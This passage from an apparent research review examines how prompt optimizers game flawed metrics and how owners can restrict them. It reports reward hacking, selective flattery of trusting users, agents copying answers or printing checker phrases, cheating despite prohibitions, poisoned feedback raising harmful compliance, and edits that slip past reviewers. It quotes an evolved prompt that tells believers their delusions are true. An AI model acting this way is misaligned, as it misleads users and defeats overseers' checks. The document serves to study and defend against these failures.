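The judge flagged 12.8% of the original requests, presumably as false alarms, since nobody had optimized them. If the judge had the same false-alarm rate on every kind of prompt and missed no gaming, the corrected rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. Because of these flags, Singhal and colleagues advise readers to trust the comparison more than the absolute rates. They also acknowledge that only a language model judged the gaming. TextGrad's prompts were almost 15 times as long as the originals, which may have given the judge more to object to.

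The PrefPO paper suggests that its method games the score less because it rewrites only the losing prompt, which gives bad changes fewer chances to accumulate. The paper does not test this explanation separately.

"Gaming" is arguably too strong a word for some of these changes. A careful person asked to write at least 50 sentences might aim for 60, and a text of 65 sentences does meet the request. The model also did pass the checks more often. Singhal and colleagues object that such shortcuts constrain the output unnecessarily and lower its quality in ways the checks don't measure. For example, a user who wanted a good 52-sentence story gets one padded to 65.

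### Scores that someone has falsified

A metric can also be wrong because someone has tampered with it. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran prompt optimizers on harmful requests and measured how often the resulting system complied with other harmful requests. They report the highest compliance rate across the 50 optimization steps, so their figures describe the worst case.

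Harmful requests alone did no damage when the optimizer received honest helpfulness scores. It responded by adding safety instructions, and compliance fell from 7% to at most 5%. When harmful answers earned higher scores instead, compliance reached 54%. The optimizer was still instructed to maximize helpfulness, but it inferred from the scores that harmful answers were being rewarded.

An owner can cause a similar problem by accident. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the helpfulness score with one for correctness, compliance peaked at 27%, even though no one had falsified any scores. Unlike the correctness score, the helpfulness score seems to have also penalized harmful answers.

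An attacker without access to the real scores could also mislead the optimizer by planting false feedback among the inputs. With the helpfulness score, this raised peak compliance by 23 percentage points, and clearly marking the boundary between the users' text and the real feedback reduced the increase to 7 points. With the correctness score, the increase was 48 points.

The resulting prompts were at least easy to spot. One told the model to be helpful regardless of legal, ethical or safety considerations, and a person who read it before use would surely have rejected it.

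### Prompts that describe the exploit

Strategies that raise the score without doing the task may generally be easier to see in text. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) argue that when an optimizer can change only the prompt, its strategy has to appear there in words, whereas reinforcement learning stores the strategy in weights that nobody can read.

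The usual way to catch a trained model gaming its reward is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But a model can make some decisions without writing any reasoning for them. This method also covers only the tasks the model is given, so strategies for rare inputs may stay hidden.

Biddulph and Carroll built three settings, each with a reward that they had deliberately made exploitable.

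| Setting | Task | Behavior that the flawed reward favors |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted multiple choice | Answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Half the questions include a hint that points to a wrong answer. | Following the hint if there is one, and otherwise answering correctly |
| Selective flattery | Reply to simulated users with false or speculative ideas. Notes from past conversations show whether each user follows AI advice uncritically. | Agreeing with the trusting users but not with the skeptical ones |
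| Word chains | Link words through common phrases, such as rock, roll and dice ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), then criticize the links. | Insisting that every link is sound, because the grader reads the criticism and may reject a link if the model admits a flaw |

The researchers optimized prompts with GEPA, trained other models with reinforcement learning, and compared the two at similar rates of gaming. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. GEPA's prompts described it in a significant majority of the cases in which they caused frequent gaming. The trained models mentioned it less consistently in all three settings. In the flattery setting, they only sometimes wrote that they didn't believe the user's claims, and very rarely that their answer depended on how trusting the user was.

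One evolved prompt for that setting instructs the model to search its notes on the user and classify them as a skeptic, who consults professionals and checks facts, or a believer, who follows advice as given. For a believer, the model should assume that "the user's suspicion is objectively true and supported by hidden knowledge or advanced tech." The prompt includes sample replies to someone who fears that the tiles at home are tracking them. In these, the model tells a skeptic that there is no scientific evidence for this, but tells a believer that industrial surveillance is "a documented reality".

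A reader could work out other parts of the reward from the prompts, as with DSPy's haiku prompt. Many included instructions to direct skeptical users to mental health professionals, and the reward required that replies to these users suggest talking to a human.

Much of the flattery prompt consisted of formatting rules for bold text, greetings and paragraph length. Biddulph and Carroll therefore developed an automatic method for removing instructions that don't contribute to the reward. In the shortened prompt, the instructions for sorting users come first and are easy to notice.

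The comparison with reinforcement learning is biased toward prompts in two ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose settings in which a model can game the reward without reasoning about it, and they note that exploits in programming tasks, which usually require planning, tend to be visible in the chain of thought. They also knew each exploit in advance and only had to check whether the text described it, while an owner reading an optimized prompt has to recognize an exploit that nobody has pointed out.

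Optimized prompts can also be revealing in less artificial settings. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA expanded an agent's system prompt from 5 lines to 195 for *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line. The additions name individual tasks from the benchmark and give exact file paths and fixes, so a reader can see that some of the advice applies only to this benchmark. One entry lists phrases, such as "SAMPLING FOR MODEL", that the automatic checker looks for in the program's output. An agent could use this entry to confirm that its program has run, or it could cheat by just printing the phrases.

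*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a learned strategy that isn't clearly a cheat. Its agents could get missing information through a designated query channel. For two Qwen models, GEPA wrote rules for predicting that information from visible features of the task, so the agents could succeed without the channel. The rules also worked on new episodes. Whether this is gaming depends on whether the owner wanted good decisions or wanted the agents to ask, but the owner can at least see from the prompt that there is a choice to make.

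### Deleting the exploit from the prompt

If a prompt describes an exploit in words, the prompt's owner can delete those words. Biddulph and Carroll call this prompt sanitization. They had a language model remove the instructions that described gaming the score and leave the rest. They expect a person could do the same, because each optimization run produces only one prompt to inspect.

After sanitization, the flawed reward generally fell, the rate of gaming fell, and the intended reward rose. The optimized prompts had contained useful advice as well as the exploit, and sanitization kept the advice. For example, it removed the flattery prompt's instructions for believers. Regardless of the user, the remaining instructions were to explain that there is no scientific evidence, refer to psychology and stress, and recommend professional help such as therapy.

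Sanitization doesn't repair the metric, however. If the owner deletes the exploit and resumes the search with the same reward, prompts that contain the exploit will again score higher. The longer-lasting benefit may be that the owner can learn from the prompt what is wrong with the metric, a use Biddulph and Carroll also suggest. In their settings, an owner who read the prompts would know to remove the hints from the multiple-choice questions and to stop showing the model's self-criticism to the word-chain grader.

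In a few cases the sanitizing model deleted the main description of the exploit but left phrases that still induced some gaming:

- In the multiple-choice setting, a hint could take the form of a fake Python script that appeared to grade the answer. The sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy the script's answer more often.
- In the flattery setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.
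- Worked examples could demonstrate the exploit without explaining it.

The models still gamed less than they had with the full prompt. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would probably notice such oddities and ask what they are for. That seems plausible for the grading script, since there is no obvious reason to mention one. The jargon is harder to recognize as odd because it looks like a rule about tone.

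### Rewards that no prompt matched

In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. This shortfall might look like a safety benefit of using only text, since part of the reward came from gaming, but the prompts may also have missed legitimate improvements.

Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to express in words. The search was also part of the problem, because GEPA failed to find better prompts by itself. When it was shown sample answers from a model that had learned the task through reinforcement learning, GEPA wrote better prompts that closed part of the gap, even without the trained model's reasoning.

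Researchers can also use the same technique to study trained models. If GEPA finds a prompt that imitates a trained model's answers, the prompt may explain in English some of what the model learned. It can't explain the behavior it fails to reproduce, which may be the behavior that most needs an explanation.

### Gaming that the prompt does not reveal

There is strong evidence that text-only optimization allows metric gaming, which has occurred in production systems as well as in settings built for the purpose. The evidence that the prompt will reveal the gaming is more mixed. Biddulph and Carroll found that it usually did in their settings, but a prompt can raise the score in several ways without describing how.

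The model may already game the metric before anyone optimizes its prompt. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the prompt asked the model to judge its phrases with a "ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often left out the self-criticism. This omission already raised the score, so there was no reason for the optimizer to add it to the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll fixed the problem by requiring the model to raise as many objections as possible to each phrase. They conclude that testing whether a metric rewards gaming may require a model that doesn't already game it. Such models could become hard to find if developers train on similarly flawed rewards.

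*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, with a hidden solution and a bug that the models could exploit. Some models cheated even when the prompt explicitly forbade it, so a reviewer who read only the prompt would wrongly expect honest behavior. The agents that copied stored answers in Wahi's system weren't told to cheat either. The evidence was in their recorded reasoning, where one agent wrote that it would output the expected text exactly.

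A reader can also miss a deletion. After the optimizer removed the tax rules, the compliance prompt contained nothing suspicious, so a reader would have had to know that the rules should be there. Comparing the new prompt with the old one would reveal the deletion but not the false label that caused it. The empty rubric was easy to spot, but a reader could not tell from it why the score had improved. The score improved because the evaluation software entered a 3 whenever it could not read a rating.

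An exploit can also be written in plain words and look like good advice. "Exactly 65 sentences" seems like an ordinary instruction unless the reader remembers that the user asked for at least 50. A reviewer might think a preamble of legal vocabulary is a sensible way to make explanations consistent. A reader can understand either instruction without knowing what the metric rewards or how the model behaved before the change.

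Reading a prompt also gives limited information about its effects. Wahi had a language model review every proposed edit before use. Over about fifty rounds of optimization, the reviewer approved six edits that lowered measured performance, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These edits were mistakes, not attempts at gaming, and a human expert might have caught more of them. But a reviewer that can't tell from the text that an edit will sharply lower the score may also miss that another edit will raise it for the wrong reason.

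Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the optimizer to write such prompts. Token-level search does produce unreadable prompts, but a reviewer can reject those on sight. The search might also adapt to its reviewer, which is more worrying. Wahi's optimizer could revise a rejected edit up to three times and kept the reviewer's objections in its context. Wahi acknowledges that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at satisfying the reviewer. An optimizer that revises in response to objections could remove the sentence that revealed an exploit but keep the exploit.

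## Which restrictions on prompts narrow behavior

An owner who does not fully trust a prompt optimizer can restrict it further, for example by capping the prompt's length or by rejecting any prompt that changes the system's answers too much. In Wahi's terms, the length cap is an artifact constraint, because it limits the text itself, and the limit on changed answers is a behavioral constraint. The behavioral constraint is closer to what the owner cares about, and Wahi derives a guarantee for it that a limit on tokens or edits cannot provide.

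### Keeping outputs close to the baseline

Let $\pi_0$ be the system's distribution of outputs under its original prompt and $\pi$ its distribution under a new one. Wahi measures the distance between them as the KL divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$d(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The gap $g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$ is the amount by which the metric overestimates the intended reward on average. If the metric's error on any single output lies within an interval of width $M$, then

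$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\le M\sqrt{d(\pi,\pi_0)/2}.$$

When the metric and the intended reward both run from 0 to 1, $M$ is at most 2. If an owner then accepts only prompts with $d$ up to 0.005, the gap can grow by at most 0.1.

The same inequality limits improvement. At a distance of 0.005, neither the score nor the intended reward can rise by more than 0.05. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA by 20 points. A gain that large requires $d$ to be at least 0.08, and at that distance the bound allows the gap between the score and the intended reward to grow by 0.4. Unless the owner knows that the metric's errors are small, no limit on $d$ can both permit large improvements and rule out large errors.

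For long answers, the limit becomes too strict to use. In the "evil twins" experiment, a harmless paraphrase of a question about star formation had a distance of 16.3 from the original. The bound is already useless at a distance of 2, because it then allows the gap to change by its full range. Estimating $d$ is also difficult, because it can require output probabilities that companies that sell access to models do not provide.

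Since $d$ is an average over inputs, a prompt can stay within the limit and still change behavior completely in rare cases. Suppose one user in a thousand mentions a refund, and a new prompt makes the system always give those users an answer that used to have a probability of 0.7%. The divergence is about 5 for these users but only 0.005 when averaged over all users.

Wahi gives a small counterexample to the idea that staying close to the baseline is enough. A system has three possible outputs, all worthless, and produces each a third of the time. The metric wrongly scores the second output 1 and the others 0.

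| Prompt | Probabilities of the three outputs | Distance from baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 0 | 0.33 |
| A | 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| B | 33.3%, 40%, 26.7% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Prompt B raises the score only by producing the overrated output more often. Prompt A makes that output rarer, but it is about 20 times as far from the baseline as prompt B, so a distance limit of 0.1 would exclude A and allow B.

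Wahi's calculation with five outputs shows that whether a restriction helps depends on which outputs the metric overrates. It compared a restricted family of output distributions, a stand-in for prompts under a budget, with less restricted methods. When the metric overrated two bad outputs that the system rarely produced, the restricted family raised the intended reward from 0.31 to 0.60, whereas picking the top-scoring answer from thousands of samples lowered it to about 0.10. When the metric overrated a worthless output that the system already produced half the time, the intended reward fell to 0.04 under the same restriction.

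Tightening a restriction cannot increase the largest possible gap, as long as every prompt allowed under the tighter rule was also allowed before. The optimizer may still end up with a worse prompt, since it rarely finds either the best or the worst one available.

### Limits on length, wording and edits

By the counting argument, a length cap excludes large amounts of unpredictable information, such as long tables of answers, but it does little to restrict behavior that someone can describe in a sentence. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fairly short text can greatly change an agent's performance. Its optimizer edits a skill file, a document of procedures that the agent reads before each task, without changing the agent's model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the optimized file raised the score on a set of spreadsheet tasks from 41.8% to 80.7%. The finished files contained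 roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens, so a cap of 2,000 tokens would hardly have restricted them.

A moderate cap on prompt length may not reduce performance much. Agrawal and colleagues found that the optimizer GEPA produced prompts up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, which adds worked examples, and that optimizers with higher scores tended to produce shorter prompts. A cap reduces performance more if a task is easier to demonstrate than to describe, because worked examples take up a lot of space.

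A readability requirement excludes nonsense strings, along with any performance they would have added, but it allows GEPA's trivia-filled prompt, which is entirely in plain English. The owner also has to decide whether a prompt counts as readable when anyone can read the words but few people could have predicted their effect, as with Promptbreeder's winning prompt "SOLUTION".

An edit budget limits how many changes the optimizer may make at each step. Yang and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of a learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. They varied the budget on questions with search results (SearchQA), spreadsheet tasks and research-level mathematics (LiveMath):

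| Edits allowed per step | SearchQA | Spreadsheets | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 78.2 | 65.3 |
| 4, in a separate comparison | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| No limit, in the same comparison | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |

The scores show no clear trend as the limit rises from 1 to 16 edits per step. Removing the limit lowered all three scores, which Yang and colleagues take as support for bounded edits. But two runs that both had a limit of four edits differ by 4.8 points on LiveMath, more than the 4.0-point drop there from removing the limit. So the evidence that a limit improves performance is weak, though a tight limit doesn't seem to reduce it.

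The budget also restricts behavior very little. Each skill file resulted from only one to four accepted edits, yet this was enough to nearly double the spreadsheet score. Wahi points out that a single edit can replace a large block of text, and that many small edits can add up to a large change if the limit applies only to each step. Limiting the total difference from the last version that a person approved would prevent this accumulation. *SkillOpt* does not include such a limit, and neither do the update rules of *Rep2Skill* (2026), a later system that also allows four edits per step.

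In the production system that Wahi ran, automatic checks rejected any proposal with more than two edited instructions or more than one new example. The optimizer's instructions allowed four edits and three examples, so a proposal could follow them and still be rejected. This mismatch caused two of the 13 recorded rejections and reversals. The rules were stricter for examples than for instructions because an optimizer can memorize a test case by copying it. Every example had to be anonymous and state a general principle, and a reviewing model looked for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case.

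### Reading the prompt before use

A human reviewer can reject openly harmful instructions, spot copied answers, and compare versions to find deleted rules. The reviewer can also remove any description of an exploit from the prompt, as in prompt sanitization. Automatic limits on length or edits do not do any of this.

A reviewer often needs to know where a rule came from, and the text may not show it. Suppose an optimized prompt contains the rule "flag every contract longer than 24 months." If 24 months is the limit in the company's policy, the rule is correct and will work on new contracts. If the optimizer inferred the number from three failed test cases, the rule may be useless. Wahi notes that the two rules can be identical word for word. Banning specific numbers would not solve the problem, because it would also exclude legitimate policy.

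Wahi's reviewing model approved six harmful edits, and only rerunning the tests revealed the damage. A human reviewer would have the same difficulty predicting a model's behavior from text.

Review by a model adds little to the compute that testing already requires. On Wahi's largest set of tests, diagnosing failures, writing an edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million. A person's time costs more, but an optimization run usually delivers only one prompt to read, perhaps a page long. If the system keeps rewriting its instructions after deployment, a person would have to keep reviewing new versions.

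### Tests the optimizer never sees

Held-out tests, which the optimizer cannot read, expose prompts that work only on the training cases. In GEPA's experiments, the optimizer could use validation scores to choose among prompts but could not see the validation questions. Wahi's production system similarly returned only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases.

On Wahi's largest set, optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is only two cases, so it is weak evidence that the improvement generalizes, although Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence.

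*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares five methods for evolving skill files and similar records, and three of them save an update without first testing whether it improves performance.

Even when prompt edits are tested, the usual rule accepts any edit that raises the average score, including one that fixes twelve cases and breaks ten. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured this damage using the optimizer of Yang and colleagues with four open models on five benchmarks. Accepted edits broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of the cases that the system had already solved, depending on the model and benchmark.

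Their alternative compares the old and new skill files case by case. Let $w$ be the number of newly solved cases and $\ell$ the number of newly broken ones. The rule accepts an edit only if

$$p=\Pr\!\left[\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(w+\ell,\ \tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)\ge w\right]$$

is below a chosen threshold, where Bin is a binomial random variable and $\lambda\ge 1$ sets how many new successes must make up for each broken case. It also requires $w>\lambda\ell$ and caps the share of solved cases that an edit may break. With $\lambda=1$, the test asks how often fair coin flips would produce a result at least this favorable. Five successes against three losses would occur by chance 36% of the time, but eight against none only 0.4% of the time.

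Under the new, stricter rule, accepted edits broke between 0% and 5.1% of solved cases. Final scores were also 8.7 points higher on average than under the usual rule, so the new rule did not limit breakage simply by rejecting edits.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers one comparison at a time, while the optimizer reuses the same validation cases at every step. If an optimizer proposed 50 useless edits and each independently had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 92% chance that at least one passed.

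New cases also don't help if the same flawed metric scores them. The preamble that satisfied Wahi's judge would have satisfied it on held-out contracts too. To detect this kind of gaming, an owner needs both new cases and an independent way to judge the answers.

### How many test cases a set of prompts needs

A fixed menu restricts the optimizer to combinations of approved parts. For example, a prompt with three slots and ten approved sentences for each slot has 1,000 possible versions. The main benefit is that ordinary testing can cover them all.

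The difficulty with testing many prompts is that some will score well by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how likely one prompt's measured average is to be far from its true average. A union bound adds up these probabilities for all the prompts. If there are $K$ possible prompts and scores run from 0 to 1, then every measured score is within $\epsilon$ of its true value with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, provided that the number of independent test cases satisfies

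$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this gives:

| Prompts the optimizer may choose from | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| One prompt, chosen before the test | 185 |
| A menu of 1,000 prompts | 530 |
| Any text of 100 tokens | About 54,000 |
| Any text of 1,000 tokens | About 540,000 |

Going from one prompt to 1,000 requires fewer than three times as many test cases, because $K$ appears inside a logarithm. The number of free-text prompts grows exponentially with their length, so the number of cases needed grows in proportion to length. All the prompts can share the same test cases, and the optimizer need not try every prompt on the menu.

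Yu and colleagues prove a similar result specifically for prompts. They count a case as solved if the model's loss on it is below a set threshold. For a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and $N$ random cases, the share of cases solved in the test differs from the true share by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)}+\sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

for every prompt of up to $L$ tokens at once, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For 100 tokens and the same accuracy as before, their formula asks for about 890,000 cases, 16 times as many as the simpler calculation. The difference comes from the constants in a more general method of proof, and both formulas grow in proportion to the prompt's length.

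The paper also proves that no formula with slower growth could work for every model. For a specially constructed transformer and set of tasks, there is almost always a prompt of $N(2-\ln\epsilon)/\ln T$ tokens that solves the $N$ sampled cases and almost none of the others. The prompt in effect encodes which cases are in the test. With $\epsilon=0.05$, a 100-token prompt can do this for about 216 cases. The bound is tight in the sense that the required number of cases must rise in proportion to prompt length, although the exact number could lie anywhere between a few hundred and tens of thousands.

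Real optimizers are unlikely to find such prompts, particularly if they cannot see the test cases. The table covers every prompt the rules allow, but a search tries only a few of them. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's instructions had a smaller gap between validation and test scores than prompts built around worked examples.

Hiding the test reduces the number of cases needed, even for free text. Suppose an optimizer submits up to 50 prompts to a hidden test and learns only whether each one passed. Each prompt can depend on the earlier results, so there are about $2^{50}$ prompts it might submit, and the formula gives about 1,900 cases. If the optimizer receives detailed scores, it can adapt more closely to the test, and the owner needs more cases. If the owner saves a fresh set for one final check of one prompt, 185 cases are enough. Wahi's 19 held-out cases guarantee an error of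 at most 0.31.

These calculations assume that the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. They also concern only the metric's average, so a menu could still contain a prompt that games the metric, such as "Always give a specific answer." A menu also prevents the optimizer from making fixes nobody anticipated, such as GEPA's instruction to search for the wider region in the Madeira question.

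The table below summarizes the seven restrictions. The values in its last column cannot be used to rank them, because some are measurements and others are calculations, and the measurements come from different tasks.

| Restriction | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length cap | Large amounts of unpredictable information | Most behavior that a sentence can describe | Room for worked examples | Yang and colleagues: a file of at most about 2,000 tokens raised GPT-5.5's spreadsheet score by 39 points |
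| Readability requirement | Nonsense strings | Readable prompts with unexpected effects | Any gains from unreadable prompts | Agrawal and colleagues: readable trivia cut accuracy from 76% to 10% |
| Edit budget | Large numbers of edits in one step | Big changes from one edit or from many steps | Little, in the available tests | Yang and colleagues: no clear trend from 1 to 16 edits |
| Fixed menu | Every prompt that nobody approved | Bad effects of approved parts | Unanticipated repairs | Calculation: 530 test cases for 1,000 prompts |
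| Human review | Openly harmful rules, copied answers, visible deletions | Effects that the text does not reveal | A reviewer's time | Wahi: a model acting as reviewer approved six harmful edits |
| Divergence limit | Large average changes in output | Exploits near the baseline, rare triggers | Large improvements | Calculation: a 20-point gain needs a divergence of at least 0.08 |
| Held-out tests | Prompts that fit only the training cases | Flaws in the metric, lucky edits | Test cases and computing time | Wang and colleagues: 2.4–45.6% of solved cases broken under the usual rule, 0–5.1% under a paired test |

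### Tools, memory and permissions

All of these restrictions assume that the software around the prompt stays the same. If an agent can create tools, store notes or start other agents, a small edit to the prompt may give it powers the owner never tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "capability creep" and gives the example of a customer service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email. The agent can send that email only if it can also run the skill and reach a mail server, so the danger depends on access that someone has already granted.

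Written memory is risky because it can change an agent's behavior without giving it any new access. Text-only optimization includes this memory, but an agent usually starts using its notes before anyone has read them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested a coding agent based on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes in its context, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it successfully produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed. The comparison was with an agent that had no notes, so some of the effect may come from adding any long text about coding.

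A single memory can be enough to make an agent unsafe. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A limit on the number of edits per step would not have prevented this change.

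The same tendency appeared in stronger models, in 40 handwritten cases where the agent's memories encouraged it to do whatever had earned good ratings. Several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed these memories against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, no model did so. Because the memories were written to mislead, the figure does not show how often ordinary memories cause harm.

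Tools that agents write for themselves can cause trouble later. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues first gave an agent a harmless task for which it could write a reusable tool, such as unpacking an archive into a folder. They then gave it a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive containing a file path that leads outside the folder. Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks, and a reviewer who read only the agent's prompt would see neither problem.

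When a prompt leads an agent to write more prompts, it is harder to say which text a restriction covers. A 50-token prompt can instruct an agent to write a detailed plan after every task and follow it next time, so capping that prompt's length does not limit the length of the instructions the agent eventually follows. An optimizer may also rely on text that never reaches the finished system. Yang and colleagues' optimizer, for example, keeps notes on which kinds of edits have worked, and these notes influence every later proposal. To restrict all the text that affects behavior, an owner has to cover memory, instructions for other agents and the optimizer's notes.

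It may seem natural to deal with these risks by adding a safety instruction. Shao and colleagues tried this in several settings, and it helped only partly:

- Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.
- When agents had to decide whether to turn software from the internet into a tool, the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of projects containing hidden malicious code. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69.0%, so almost a third still got through.
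- An optimizer that rearranged the steps of a coding system lowered its refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the new arrangement looked harmless. Adding a safety instruction raised the rate only to 13.1%.

The effect of a written rule depends on all the other text the model reads. After Wahi removed the tools from some agents, their prompts still contained commands to use them, and the agents got stuck in loops. A polite instruction at the end of the prompt not to call tools didn't override the earlier command. The loops stopped only when Wahi moved the instruction up and stated that it took priority. An optimizer that can edit the prompt could undo such a fix by moving or deleting one sentence.

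Automatic scans for dangerous instructions have a similar weakness. Wahi's scan searched for known phrases, and Wahi acknowledges that other wording could get past it. Removing file access is more reliable. Agents that had copied stored answers could no longer do so once they had neither the tools nor the files, regardless of their prompts.

Developers therefore have to set permissions in software that the optimizer cannot edit. For instance, the Madeira pipeline's search module should have credentials only for the search engine. If a new prompt contains an instruction to send an email, the request fails even if the model tries to obey. Wahi applies the same principle to the optimizer. The models that diagnose failures and write edits have no tools and cannot apply their own edits, and Wahi rejects any edit that fails an automatic check, even if the reviewing model approved it.

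The owner also needs to repeat the checks when moving an approved text to another system, because the agent there may have different tools. Skill files move easily between systems, and a harmful instruction in one might transfer just as well as a useful one. Yang and colleagues optimized a skill file for spreadsheet tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and then used it in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, where it raised the score from 22.1% to 81.8%.

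Fixed permissions don't prevent an agent from misusing access that it needs for its job. A customer service agent may have to issue refunds, for example, but its owner can have the payment software limit the amount, check that the customer qualifies and require a person's approval for exceptions. With these checks, the agent in the refund simulation could still have learned the same bad lesson from its high rating, but the software would have stopped its next unreasonable refund.
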